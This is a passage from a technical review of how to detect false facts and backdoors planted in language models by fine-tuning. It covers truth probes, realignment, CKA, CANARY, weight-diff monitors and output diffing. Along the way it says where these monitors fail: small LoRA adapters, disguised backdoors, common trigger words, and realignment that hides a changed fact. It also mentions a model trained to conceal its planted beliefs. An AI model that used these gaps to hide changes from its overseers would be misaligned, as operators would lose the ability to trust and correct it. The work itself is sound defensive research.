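Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B by training it on synthetic documents, then tested truth probes on those facts. The facts had four levels of plausibility. The most plausible were invented events from after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. Nothing in the training data contradicted these. The next most plausible were invented events from before the training data ended, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022. The other two levels were subtle technical errors and blatant falsehoods.

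They use the term belief depth for how closely an implanted fact behaves like one learned in ordinary training, and they measured it with three tests:

- **Generality:** whether the model uses the fact in tasks that never mention it. With the false law of gravity, for example, the model changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.
- **Robustness:** whether the model keeps to the fact under challenge. The researchers told models that they had just been trained on something false, asked them to find errors in text that assumed the fact, and had another model argue against it over four turns.
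- **Internal representation:** whether the hidden states for the planted claim resemble those for true statements.

On the first two tests, the blatant falsehoods were again the weakest. The model with the false law of gravity, for example, used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Having Qwen3-32B think for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering had almost no effect on whether it asserted six implanted facts. A persuasive system prompt made a model use the false fact in its work, but the model often gave the fact up in a debate.

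For the internal test, they trained a standard probe on layer 35 of the edited model, using 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. They then counted how often the probe scored the planted statement in a fact pair as true and the original one as false. This happened most of the time at every level except the blatant falsehoods.

So the useful sign of a planted falsehood is a reversal, where a statement that scored as true in the old model scores as false in the new one. An operator can't find planted falsehoods by searching only the new model for statements that a probe scores as false, because the planted claim will usually score as true and the true fact as false. Looking for reversals may also help when the operator has guessed the wrong false answer. If planting the claim that Lyon is the capital of France lowers the score for "The capital of France is Paris", the operator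 can see the change without testing any statement about Lyon. Slocum and colleagues did not quite show this, because their statements came from multiple-choice questions that included the planted answer.

A reversed reading doesn't show how firmly the falsehood is established, though. The standard probe also gave mostly reversed readings for the system prompt, which changed no weights and whose effects often collapsed when the model was challenged. An operator should therefore take all readings with the same neutral prompt.

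Slocum and colleagues then tested whether any linear probe could tell planted falsehoods from real knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and also tested 20 facts they had not implanted. The implanted true facts prevented a probe from succeeding just by recognising material from the synthetic documents. For each of the 60 facts, they trained a probe on the other 59 and tested it on the one left out. These stricter probes identified most of the planted falsehoods but missed all the invented events from after the training data ended and three of the five from before.

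The most plausible falsehoods were thus the hardest to distinguish from knowledge. The stricter probes were also trained on other planted falsehoods, correctly labelled as false, which an operator would not have without already knowing about the attack. Some of these probes' success may also have come from the style of the synthetic documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text. The researchers found that one of the probes relied partly on how normal a statement seemed. A falsehood planted in plainer prose might be harder to detect.

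The total failure on events after the training cutoff matters less for a watch list, because the original model had never learned what really happened and so had no fact to lose. Events before the cutoff are the better comparison, but five facts are too few for a reliable rate. An operator who has the old model can also compare readings before and after the update, which the tests of the stricter probes did not do.

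### How often an update breaks a probe

The before-and-after comparison works only if the probe still works on the new model. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on the open models Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B and applied them unchanged to updated versions. Duan tested 2,520 combinations of model, probe, update, layer and training run, defining a large drop as a loss of at least 0.05 in AUROC and an unusable probe as one whose AUROC fell below 0.70.

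| Update | Cases | Large drops | Unusable probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (three kinds) | 840 | 0.8–3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 720 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged into the original weights | 720 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| LoRA on a quantised model | 240 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Quantisation stores a model's numbers with less precision so that the model needs fewer resources to run. It is meant to preserve the model's behaviour, whereas fine-tuning is meant to change it. The difference in the table is large enough to justify retesting every probe after any fine-tuning and spot-checking after quantisation.

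The percentages are less certain than they would be if the 2,520 cases were independent. The 1,680 fine-tuning cases came from only eight trained adapters, four for each model. The merged versions contained the same changes as the unmerged ones and failed in almost exactly the same cases, so they add little evidence. Duan also did not test continual pre-training, where an update can change every weight.

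The four probes detected harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and the difference between unsafe requests and similar safe ones, but none measured truth. The rate of large drops ranged from 57% for the personal information probe to 8% for the probe that distinguished unsafe requests from similar safe ones. This may be partly because some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information from text. If so, a probe is most at risk when an update trains the model on the probe's own subject. For example, a truth probe for medicine would be most at risk during an update on medicine, which is when a medical operator would need it most.

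A small fall in AUROC can also hide a more serious loss. The high-stakes probe's median AUROC fell by only 0.014 over all the updates, but when the probe was set to give false alarms on 1% of negative cases, the median share of positive cases it detected fell by almost 12 percentage points.

The information usually survived in a form that the old probe couldn't read. In 42 cases, Duan trained a new probe on the updated model, and it typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. A cheaper repair, realignment, keeps the old probe and translates the new hidden states for it. The operator runs the same prompts through both models and fits a matrix A that maps each new state as closely as possible onto the old one, for example by minimising

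sum over prompts x of ‖A · h_new(x) − h_old(x)‖²

The probe then scores A · h_new instead of h_new. This requires the old model and some text, but no true or false labels. Duan tried it in 216 cases, of which 111 needed repair, and it worked in all 111. The standard was lenient, because a repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70. But the personal-information probe, which had degraded most, returned almost exactly to its original level. Scrambling the pairs of old and new states made performance much worse, so the repair depended on matching states correctly.

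### Whether the truth direction survives training

A model's representation of truth may be more stable than those of the properties Duan studied. Du and colleagues trained truth probes on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and applied them to two later versions, one after supervised fine-tuning and one after full assistant training. On six topics, the old probes did at most 2.3 percentage points worse than probes trained on the later version, and often did slightly better. Steering the later model's answers with the base model's truth direction also worked about as well as steering with its own. A refusal direction, which can make a model decline a request, transferred much less well. On harmless prompts, steering the fully trained model with its own refusal direction produced refusals every time, but steering it with the base model's direction did so only 8% of the time.

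This appears to conflict with Duan's finding that a probe for telling unsafe requests from similar safe ones stayed stable. But Duan started from models that could already refuse, while Du and colleagues started from one that had not yet learned to. A direction seems most likely to change when training teaches the model to use the corresponding property in a new way. Training an assistant doesn't usually reverse facts, so although the truth direction stayed stable during that training, it might not survive an update full of falsehoods.

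Du and colleagues also copied hidden states between versions. States from the base model almost always worked in the later versions, but states from the later versions often failed in the base model, so the later versions had developed new ways to represent facts. An old probe could miss what these new representations contain.

Laubrock's results suggest that a probe's reliability after post-training depends on where in the prompt it reads hidden states. In the main experiment, Laubrock asked six models, before and after post-training, whether German texts were written by people or by AI. Probes that read the text itself transferred between versions with little loss. Probes that read the end of the prompt, just before the model answers, lost much more, and the loss grew towards the upper layers. Most of the probes on the text had near-perfect scores, which makes small losses hard to detect.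 Laubrock also tested truth judgments in two models and found losses at the end of the prompt, but did not compare them with results from the tokens of the statement.

Du and colleagues took their readings at the end of the prompt and found hardly any loss. They chose the layer where truth was most strongly encoded and put four worked examples in each prompt. Either choice might explain the difference. Until someone tests truth probes at both positions, it is probably safer to take readings at the last token of the statement, in a middle layer and before any question.

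Laubrock also showed that a model's answers can change while a probe's reading stays the same. In the Apertus base model, a probe separated true from false negated statements almost perfectly, but the model's own answers mostly ranked them the wrong way round, with an AUROC of about 0.27. After supervised fine-tuning, the answers were almost perfect too. The training had changed how the model used information it already had. In the authorship task, by contrast, post-training made the answers less accurate on average, although probes could still recover the information from the texts. A truth probe alone could miss this kind of damage, so the operator still needs the preference margin and some written answers.

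In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested a different kind of stability in 21 models whose weights did not change. They relabelled statements about fictional or invented things, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", as true and retrained the probe. They counted how many of the real facts it had scored as true it now did not. The median share was below 2% for city locations, 4% for medical uses of drugs and 8% for word definitions. Putting 100 such statements in the prompt changed the models' answers much more. With invented names, the median model stopped accepting 49% to 67% of the facts about cities and words that it had accepted before.

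These results suggest that a few doubtful labels won't ruin a truth probe, and that surrounding text can strongly affect a model's answers to direct questions. They don't show that a probe would tolerate changed weights. The facts that models abandoned would be poor choices for a watch list because they were often ambiguous or obscure. One was that Lima is in the United States, which is true of Lima, Ohio.

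### Telling a changed fact from a changed representation

A truth monitor can't adopt Duan's repair unchanged. In Duan's experiments, the correct label never changed, because a prompt that contained a phone number before the update still contained one afterwards. Any change in the reading was therefore an error, and a repair succeeded if it restored the old performance. A planted falsehood changes what a truth probe is supposed to detect, so a repair that restores the old reading for "The capital of France is Marseille" hides the damage.

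Leaving the probe unchanged avoids this, but makes it unclear why a probe margin turns negative. The update may have changed the fact stored in the model, or it may have rotated the hidden states so that the probe's weights no longer point along the truth direction.

Retraining the probe on the new model removes the effect of rotation but can also hide changed facts. If the operator includes the watched facts in the training set with their original labels, the regression will usually reproduce those labels, because a hidden state may contain 4,096 numbers, and a linear probe with more weights than training statements can fit almost any set of labels. The reading for Paris would then show only that the operator had labelled the statement true.

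Leaving the monitored facts out of the training set solves most of this problem. Slocum and colleagues' standard probes worked because they were trained on general knowledge unrelated to the planted fact, and because each model had only one planted fact. If an update had also falsified many of the training statements, their labels would no longer match the new model's representations of them. The probe might then be fitted to another property that matched the labels, such as familiar wording.

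Realignment carries the same risk even though it uses no labels. If the prompts used to fit A include the statement about Marseille, the fitting will try to turn its new hidden state back into the old one, in which the statement scored as false. A matrix for a model with 4,096 numbers per hidden state has almost 17 million entries, easily enough to do this for a few hundred prompts. The partial remedy is to fit A on unrelated prompts and then check it on control facts. Invented probe margins show how this would work for an update that rotates the hidden states and also falsifies one fact:

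| Reading | Control facts (average) | Falsified fact |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, old probe | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| New model, old probe | +2.0 | −1.5 |
| New model, realigned on unrelated prompts | +5.8 | −4.0 |
| New model, realigned on prompts that include the falsified fact | +5.9 | +5.5 |

With the old probe alone, the margins of the control facts have fallen so far that the negative reading for the falsified fact is hard to trust. Realigning on unrelated prompts restores the controls and leaves the falsified fact clearly negative, so rotation is no longer a good explanation. If the realignment prompts include the falsified fact, its reading becomes almost normal and the controls still look fine. The controls can therefore reveal a failed realignment, but not one that has hidden the change the operator is looking for. Only keeping the watched facts out of the realignment prompts protects against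 that.

It is difficult to choose how unrelated the prompts should be. An update on medical text may alter the hidden states for medicine more than those for sport. A matrix fitted on sports prompts would then leave some of the medical change uncorrected, and intact facts about drugs could look falsified. A matrix fitted on medical prompts would correct the change better, but if the attacker has falsified hundreds of doses, a matrix fitted on text about doses might learn to undo that pattern. A reasonable compromise is to fit the matrix on medical text that mentions none of the watched drugs, and to use control facts from the same field, such as basic anatomy. An operator can also restrict A, for example to pure rotations, which limits its ability to correct individual statements.

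The operator can test the whole procedure by training a copy of the old model on a mix of text from the planned update and synthetic documents that assert a harmless false fact. Slocum and colleagues used such documents to plant false facts. If the realigned probe shows the planted fact reversing while the controls hold steady, realignment has not hidden the change. The test requires an extra training run, and a probe that detects a fact planted with 40,000 documents may still miss one planted with a few hundred.

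## Comparing hidden states without a list of facts

Preference margins and truth probes both need a watch list, but an attacker can easily change a fact that isn't on it. An operator can avoid this problem by running the old and new models on the same ordinary text, with no true or false answers attached, and measuring how they differ. Researchers call this model diffing.

Without a list of facts, the comparison gives a vaguer signal, showing that something has changed but not which fact. A new writing style or ten thousand harmless articles will also change the model, so the operator needs to compare it with a similar model updated only on clean data, and still has to work out what any extra change means.

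### One similarity score for each layer

The simplest comparison is linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which dates from *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). The operator runs a set of prompts through both models and saves the hidden state of each prompt's last token at one layer. The old model's states form a table X, with a row for each prompt and a column for each number in the hidden state. The new model's states form a table Y. After subtracting each column's average from its entries, the operator computes

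CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

*RL's Razor* (2025) gives an equivalent definition of CKA. Each model has a table of how similarly it represents every pair of prompts, and CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables. Suppose the old model represents a question about Paris much like one about Rome and quite unlike one about insulin. If the new model does the same, CKA stays high, even if every number in the hidden states is different. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) points out that rotating all the hidden states, or scaling them by the same factor, leaves the score unchanged. A rotation that would break a truth probe therefore does not change CKA.

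Churina and colleagues calculated CKA between clean and poisoned checkpoints of Qwen2.5 and report that it stayed high overall. It dropped noticeably in the earliest and final layers, while the middle layers changed little. The early drop was much larger when all the text about the facts was false, which doesn't fit well with their other results, which placed the damage near the final layers. An operator who relied on the overall score would have had little reason to worry, although the heavily poisoned models gave mostly false answers.

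CKA can miss a change in which of two answers the model prefers, because that preference depends on only one direction in the hidden state. The preference could flip for all 52 facts while the hidden states kept most of their overall pattern.

In a realistic update, most prompts would concern facts that nobody had edited. Suppose an operator uses 1,000 prompts, and the update completely scrambles the hidden states for five of them. About 99% of the entries in the table of pairs (995² out of 1,000²) involve only the other prompts, so CKA falls only to about 0.99, and ordinary drift could easily lower it by more.

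The score is also biased upwards when there are few prompts. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that CKA tends towards 1, even for unrelated data, as the number of columns grows relative to the number of rows. With 52 prompts and 2,048 random numbers per prompt, two unrelated tables would score about 0.98. The bias is smaller for real hidden states, which vary mostly along a few directions, but a high score on 52 prompts is still weak evidence that little has changed. A corrected version of CKA removes the bias, and using several thousand prompts reduces it.

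### CANARY: filtering the difference before measuring it

Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, tries to separate meaningful changes from changes in style before adding them up. The method relies on a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + … + b

Here each v is a direction, known as a feature, each f is that feature's strength, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the dictionary so that the sum closely reproduces the hidden state even though nearly all the strengths are zero. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something recognisable, such as drug doses or bulleted lists. Parekh's autoencoders captured 74% to 88% of the variation in the hidden states, and the method does not capture the rest.

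The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on hidden states from a middle layer of the old model.
2. Run 10 to 30 prompts from the relevant field through both models. For each prompt x, subtract the old model's hidden state at the last token from the new model's. The result is Δh(x).
3. Encode Δh(x) as features, and set to zero the ones that reflect style. Parekh finds these by artificially exaggerating the difference between the two models and noting which features weaken most. They mainly concern formatting, punctuation and tone.
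4. Decode the remaining features into a list of numbers and add up their squares: S(x) = ‖Dec(mask(Enc(Δh(x))))‖².
5. Average S(x) over the prompts, and raise the alarm if the average is more than two standard deviations above the mean for clean updates.

Parekh describes the method as needing no labels, because nobody has to mark prompts or answers as harmful. But it does need at least one clean twin, and preferably several, because the mean and standard deviation in step 5 come from models fine-tuned on data known to be harmless. An operator who has only the old model and a suspect one can calculate a score but can't tell whether it is high.

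The experiments mixed harmful medical advice into harmless medical examples and fine-tuned four small models on the result.

| Model | Harmful share of examples | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1–20% | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, small LoRA adapter | 2–15% | 0.82–0.86 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5% | at least 0.95 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 5% | about 0.82 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10% | 1.000 |

In the abstract, Parekh claims an AUROC of 1.000 at a harmful share of 1% "across four model architectures". The table supports this only for the smallest model. Parekh tested the others at 5% or 10%, and SmolLM2 did much worse because its scores varied far more after clean training.

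The LoRA result may matter most in practice. Parekh argues that an attacker could use a small LoRA adapter to evade the monitor, but that training so few weights would also limit the harm they could do. However, many operators use LoRA because it needs less compute, so the weaker signal is a problem even when nobody is trying to evade the monitor.

The score did not respond to every kind of training. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-0.5B on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.5. Parekh did not try an update that corrected real medical guidelines, which would have been a harder test.

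### Whether CANARY's figures fit together

Several of the numbers are hard to reconcile. At a harmful share of 1%, Parekh reports an effect size of 3.28, meaning that the average contaminated score was 3.28 standard deviations above the average clean one. If the scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, this implies

AUROC = Φ(3.28 / √2) ≈ 0.99

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. With the alarm at two standard deviations, the hit rate would be Φ(3.28 − 2), or about 90%. Parekh reports 1.000 for both. An AUROC of 0.99 is close enough, but missing one contaminated model in ten is quite different from missing none. Very small samples or scores that aren't normally distributed could explain the gap.

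The number of independent models behind the AUROC is also unclear. Parekh compares the suspect model's prompt scores with those of a clean reference and mentions "multiple seeds" without giving a number. Scores from thirty prompts run through one model are not thirty independent tests of the monitor. Estimating how often the monitor would raise an alarm after a harmless update would require many clean updates, with one average score from each.

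The size of the effect raises a different question, because it barely depends on how much harmful text there was. It was 3.28 at a share of 1%, 2.99 at 10% and 3.67 at 20%. If the score rose in proportion to the harmful share, the effect at 20% would have been about 66. Parekh's formula for the smallest detectable share assumes exactly this proportionality:

r* = Φ⁻¹(AUROC*) · σ√2 / c

Here r* is the smallest detectable share, AUROC* is the accuracy the operator wants, σ is the standard deviation of clean scores and c is the rise in the score per unit of harmful share. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, Parekh gives σ = 0.59 and c ≈ 25 and concludes that the limit is about 0.3%. With a target AUROC of 0.95, those constants actually give

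r* = 1.645 × 0.59 × 1.414 / 25 ≈ 5.5%

A limit of 0.3% would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.54, barely better than guessing. The formula also predicts an AUROC of only 0.62 at a share of 1%, where Parekh reports 1.000. The two differ because c isn't constant; the reported effect sizes imply a value of about 194 at a share of 1% and about 11 at 20%. So the formula doesn't describe the experiment, and Parekh's use of it to predict results for larger models is unsupported.

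A flat effect might mean that the score saturates because training data with 1% harmful examples is enough to activate the relevant features fully. Or the monitor might be responding to some other difference between the clean and contaminated runs. The results for the legal persona and random tokens are evidence against this, but trying shares far below 1% would be a better test. If the effect were still about 3 at 0.01%, something other than harmful advice would probably be responsible.

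Parekh also tested whether the score for a single prompt could distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones and jailbreaks. CANARY's AUROC was 0.96, compared with 0.88 for the size of the unfiltered difference in hidden states, so the filtering helped. But a standard measure of how much the two models' output probabilities differ also scored 0.96, and it requires neither an autoencoder nor access to hidden states. Parekh did not compare the two methods on whole checkpoints, so the paper doesn't show that examining hidden states detects contamination any better than comparing output probabilities.

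The autoencoder adds a set of features that researchers can inspect and switch off. In a Qwen2.5-0.5B model with a harmful share of 5%, Parekh set 16 features to zero while the model was running. The rate of harmful answers fell from 70% to 10%, and the model predicted text as well as before, but this doesn't show whether its ordinary medical advice was still good. The 70% figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that harm stays out of the model's answers until the share exceeds 7.5%. For a planted fact, suppressing features might stop the model from naming Marseille, but there is no reason to expect the model to name Paris again.

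Harmful medical advice is easier to detect than a few false facts. Thousands of reckless answers push the model in roughly the same direction, so almost any medical prompt can show the effect. One false dose may affect only prompts about that drug, and a set of 30 prompts could easily include none about it. CANARY does not need fact pairs, but the operator still has to guess which subject the prompts should cover.

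### Looking for changes in the weights

A comparison of weights does not depend on having the right prompts. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the old model's weights from the new model's and look for the largest patterns in the difference. For each of two matrices in every layer, they compute

ΔW = W_new − W_old = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

This is a singular value decomposition, which splits the change into simple parts, ordered from strongest to weakest. For each part, when the matrix's input resembles v, the new model adds output along the direction u, and σ sets how much. The two matrices are the last ones in the layer's attention block and in its feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, and both write directly into the hidden state. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 strongest u directions from each matrix, or 40 per layer.

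They then monitor these directions while the model is in use. For each direction, they record the highest and lowest cosine similarity with the hidden states in ordinary traffic, and flag any input that falls outside that range. False alarms are common at first but become rarer as the ranges widen. After n inputs, the next one has about a 1 in n chance of setting a new high in a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. For a model with 36 layers, t is 1,440, so the bound falls below 1% only after 288,000 inputs. The actual rate is lower than the bound because many directions respond to the same inputs.

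The tests used backdoored models, which comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase appears. In eight of nine setups, the monitor flagged at least 93% of the triggered responses, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of normal inputs. In the ninth, it flagged only 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were also common in the normal traffic. On models trained to forget a topic, the monitor flagged between 36% and 95% of the responses about that topic.

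This monitor's failure on common trigger words suggests that it would also be bad at detecting false facts, which come up in response to ordinary questions. If users ask about France while the monitor is learning its normal ranges, those ranges will include the model's changed reaction.

The same directions could be more useful for an inspection before release. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three open models and had GPT-5.1 summarise the ones that scored highest and lowest on each direction. In OLMo 7B, this revealed three directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, although these prompts made up only about 0.1% of the training examples they sampled. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of the examples but appeared in no direction. The amount of text on a subject is evidently a poor guide to whether the method will find it. To be caught,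 a false claim scattered through billions of tokens of news would have to cause one of the 20 largest changes in some matrix, and someone would then have to notice that it was false.

### Tests on planted false facts

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) applied model diffing to planted false facts, which neither CANARY nor *Watch the Weights* included. Their paper, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of which had learned false facts from synthetic documents like those of Slocum and colleagues. They ran 10,000 random web texts through each model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in hidden states at each of the first five tokens.

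After a model was trained on false baking advice, this average difference translated into words such as "culinary", although the web texts had nothing to do with baking. Every training document was about baking, so a constant push towards that subject helped the model predict all of them. CKA would miss this push because it subtracts the column averages, which removes any shift that all prompts share.

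Minder and colleagues gave these readings to a GPT-5 agent, which could also put up to five prompts to both models. It identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent without the readings did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Both agents were worse at finding the details, with the first scoring at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models and the other for 1%.

The traces faded quickly as the training data became more varied. Adding one ordinary document for every ten false ones weakened them substantially. With equal numbers of each, no agent averaged above 2, the grade for naming the subject. Broad training of a chat assistant left almost no readable trace. These limits are serious for an operator, because false documents might make up only one in thousands in an ordinary update.

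Two studies from 2026 got better results from the models' outputs alone. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared the scores that the old and new models gave to every possible next token in 1,000 web texts. They took the 100 tokens whose scores had risen most at each position, then listed the tokens that appeared most often. This method found more relevant words than the average hidden-state difference at every mixture of documents they tried, up to two ordinary documents for each one about the planted facts. They also applied it to a model that had 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer and had then been trained to hide them. The list contained words related to about a third of these beliefs.

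Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, recovered specific claims. They had the new model write text from an empty prompt or a single word such as "The", while exaggerating its differences from the old model at every token:

log p(token) ∝ (1 + β) log p_new(token) − β log p_old(token)

With β = 1, each token's weight is its new probability squared, divided by its old one. In the earlier example, the update lowers "Paris" from 0.60 to 0.30 and raises "Marseille" from 0.02 to 0.10. The weights are then 0.15 for Paris and 0.50 for Marseille, so the exaggerated text is more likely to name Marseille than Paris. The operator doesn't have to suspect Marseille beforehand, but the text has to reach the subject of France on its own.

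Brzozowski and colleagues tested 20 models, each trained on one of five sets of false facts. For 16 of them, the summary of the recovered text earned an average grade of at least 4, which required two or more exact details, such as names or numbers. Minder and colleagues' older method averaged 2.4 on the same scale and took about 48 minutes per model, while the new method took 17 seconds. Brzozowski and colleagues count 19 wins out of 20 over the older method, but one of the 19 is a tie in their table.

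All 20 models learned their false facts through LoRA. This counts against Parekh's argument that LoRA is self-defeating for an attacker, though these adapters may have been larger than Parekh's. The models were also easy cases because their training concentrated on a single subject.

The recovered text also kept mentioning a fictional Dr Elena Rodriguez, who was variously a baking researcher, a drug regulator and an expert on Roman concrete. The model that wrote the synthetic documents had reused her across unrelated subjects, and she appeared in 25% to 56% of the documents in four of the five sets. The method recovers whatever the training text repeated, true or false, so someone still has to check the results.

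*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) compares the models' hidden states using a crosscoder. This is a sparse autoencoder with a single dictionary for both models and two versions of each feature's direction, one for the old model and one for the new. If the two versions are equally long, both models use the feature, but if the old version is much shorter, the feature may be new. Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss small changes, so *Delta-Crosscoder* adds a training objective that favors features that predict the difference between the models.

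In tests of this method on two models with planted false facts, one feature accounted for most of the change in each model. Adding the baking feature to the original model made it agree that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, a claim it had correctly denied before. This is better evidence than a list of related words because it shows that the feature can cause the false answer.

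Kassem and colleagues checked for false discoveries by comparing two identical copies of a model. One copy's share of each feature's combined length stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means no difference, so the method found no false changes. But that test is too easy, because even a clean update changes many hidden states. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, warns that a feature can look new when training has only rotated its direction, and recommends treating apparently new features as hypotheses. Comparing the old model with a twin given a clean update would show how many of these features an ordinary update produces.

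### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it needs | What it can name | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Hidden states from both models on the same prompts | The layer that changed | A few changed facts among many prompts; any shift that all prompts share |
| CANARY | The same, plus a sparse autoencoder and scores from clean updates | Features, and the prompts that changed most | Facts that its prompts do not touch; some changes made with LoRA |
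| *Watch the Weights* | Both models' weights and a large sample of traffic | Subjects, from the conversations that score highest and lowest | Small changes; false answers to common questions |
| Output comparisons | Both models' scores for the next token | Subjects, and sometimes exact claims | Facts diluted in a lot of ordinary text |

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares methods that use weights, hidden states and outputs on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. The study is the best guide to how these approaches differ, although none of the models had planted false facts. The most successful method used a refined Jacobian lens to translate the main directions of the weight change into words. In 11 of 12 settings, the top ten words included one for the hidden behaviour. Comparing outputs worked just as well on backdoors that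 nobody had tried to disguise.

Disguised backdoors were harder to detect. Some variants escaped the comparisons of outputs and hidden states, others escaped the comparison of weights, and no single method worked against every disguise. An operator worried about a deliberate attack should therefore use at least two methods that examine different things.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control for each backdoor, using the same prompts with normal answers. Two results had looked like detections when they compared the suspect model only with the original, but the controls showed that they were not. One method, for example, ranked the trigger phrase near the top, but it also did so for a control in which the phrase had no effect. The method had found text that the model had learned to recognize, including every unusual phrase in the prompts. The same could easily happen with facts.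 Training on harmless travel writing could push "Marseille" up any of these lists, so the operator would still have to ask both models about the capital of France.

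## Setting the alarm: false alarms, missed changes and cost

A fall in a preference margin means little until the operator knows how far margins fall in updates with nothing wrong. The operator should measure this normal drift and choose the alarm thresholds before the real update begins, because someone who has already seen the readings can usually find a threshold that gives the result they hoped for. The procedure has five steps:

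1. Collect trusted text that resembles the planned update in subject, style and length. Train several copies of the old model on it with the planned settings, changing only the random seed, which controls things like the order of the text. These copies are the clean twins.
2. Score every watched fact in each twin at the checkpoints planned for the real update, and record how far its margin has fallen from the old model's.
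3. Use those falls to set one threshold for each fact and another for the list as a whole.
4. Train one more copy on the trusted text plus some harmless planted falsehoods, and check whether the alarm goes off.
5. Write the thresholds down, start the real update and leave them alone.

Churina and colleagues saved extra checkpoints around the first flip they saw. The extra checkpoints help explain how flips happen, but an operator who chose readings this way would overestimate how well the alarm works.

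### How much clean updates differ

Two copies of a model trained on the same text can turn out quite differently. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed. It scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on their Greek benchmark. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect they had measured from changing the training data or method. They had already built five more training sets in response to smaller differences.

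They estimate how many runs of each version it takes to detect a real difference Δ as

n ≈ 2 · ((1.96 + 1.28) · σ / Δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate and 1.28 to a 90% chance of detection. With their σ of 4.4 points, detecting a difference of 6.3 points would take about 11 runs of each version, and 3.2 points would take about 40.

An operator is worse off, because there is only one real update and its noise can't be averaged out. Even with unlimited twins, the smallest difference the operator could detect at those rates would be 3.24σ, or about 14 points on this benchmark. The margins of individual facts may vary more or less than the benchmark score, so the operator has to measure how much they vary.

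When repeated runs are too expensive, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes estimating the noise from how much the score varies over the last few checkpoints of a single run. This could miss differences between runs. For example, the run that scored 68.7 might have looked steady from one checkpoint to the next.

The twins also have to resemble the real update. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a drift detector raised alarms on 29 of 45 batches of data that contained no fault. The batches came from three levels of demand, but the detector's reference data came from only one, so demand really had changed in two-thirds of the batches. A twin trained on sports news would be a similarly poor baseline for a medical update, because the medical update would probably move medical facts more even if every word in it were true. Medical text that is known to be clean is hard to find, and text from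 a few trusted publishers may be the best available.

### A threshold for each fact

Facts differ in how much they move. In nine of Churina and colleagues' training setups, the same few questions kept appearing at the top and bottom of their rankings. A single threshold in nats would therefore be too strict for some facts and too lax for others, so it makes sense to measure each fall against that fact's normal drift:

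z = (d − m) / s

Here d is the drop in the fact's margin during the real update, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the same drop across the twins.

The threshold for z depends on how many readings the operator takes. With 52 facts, 36 layers and 12 checkpoints, there are 22,464 readings. If each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, an update with nothing wrong will produce about 225 false alarms. The easiest improvement is to base the alarm on the output margin and look at individual layers only after the alarm goes off. That leaves 624 readings and about six false alarms.

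To reduce false alarms further, the operator can divide the acceptable error rate by the number of readings (the Bonferroni correction). For 1,000 facts at one checkpoint and an overall rate of 5%, the rate per fact is 0.005%. If drift follows a normal distribution, this puts the threshold at 3.9 standard deviations. Allowing for 12 checkpoints raises it to about 4.5. Monitoring more facts reduces sensitivity only slightly, since 10,000 facts at one checkpoint need a threshold of 4.4.

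The amount of damage the alarm misses depends mainly on the noise. Suppose the margin for Paris over Marseille falls by 2.3 nats more than normal, a tenfold drop in the odds. A threshold of 3.9 standard deviations will catch the fall about 76% of the time if the margin's standard deviation is 0.5 nats, but only about 6% of the time if it is 1 nat.

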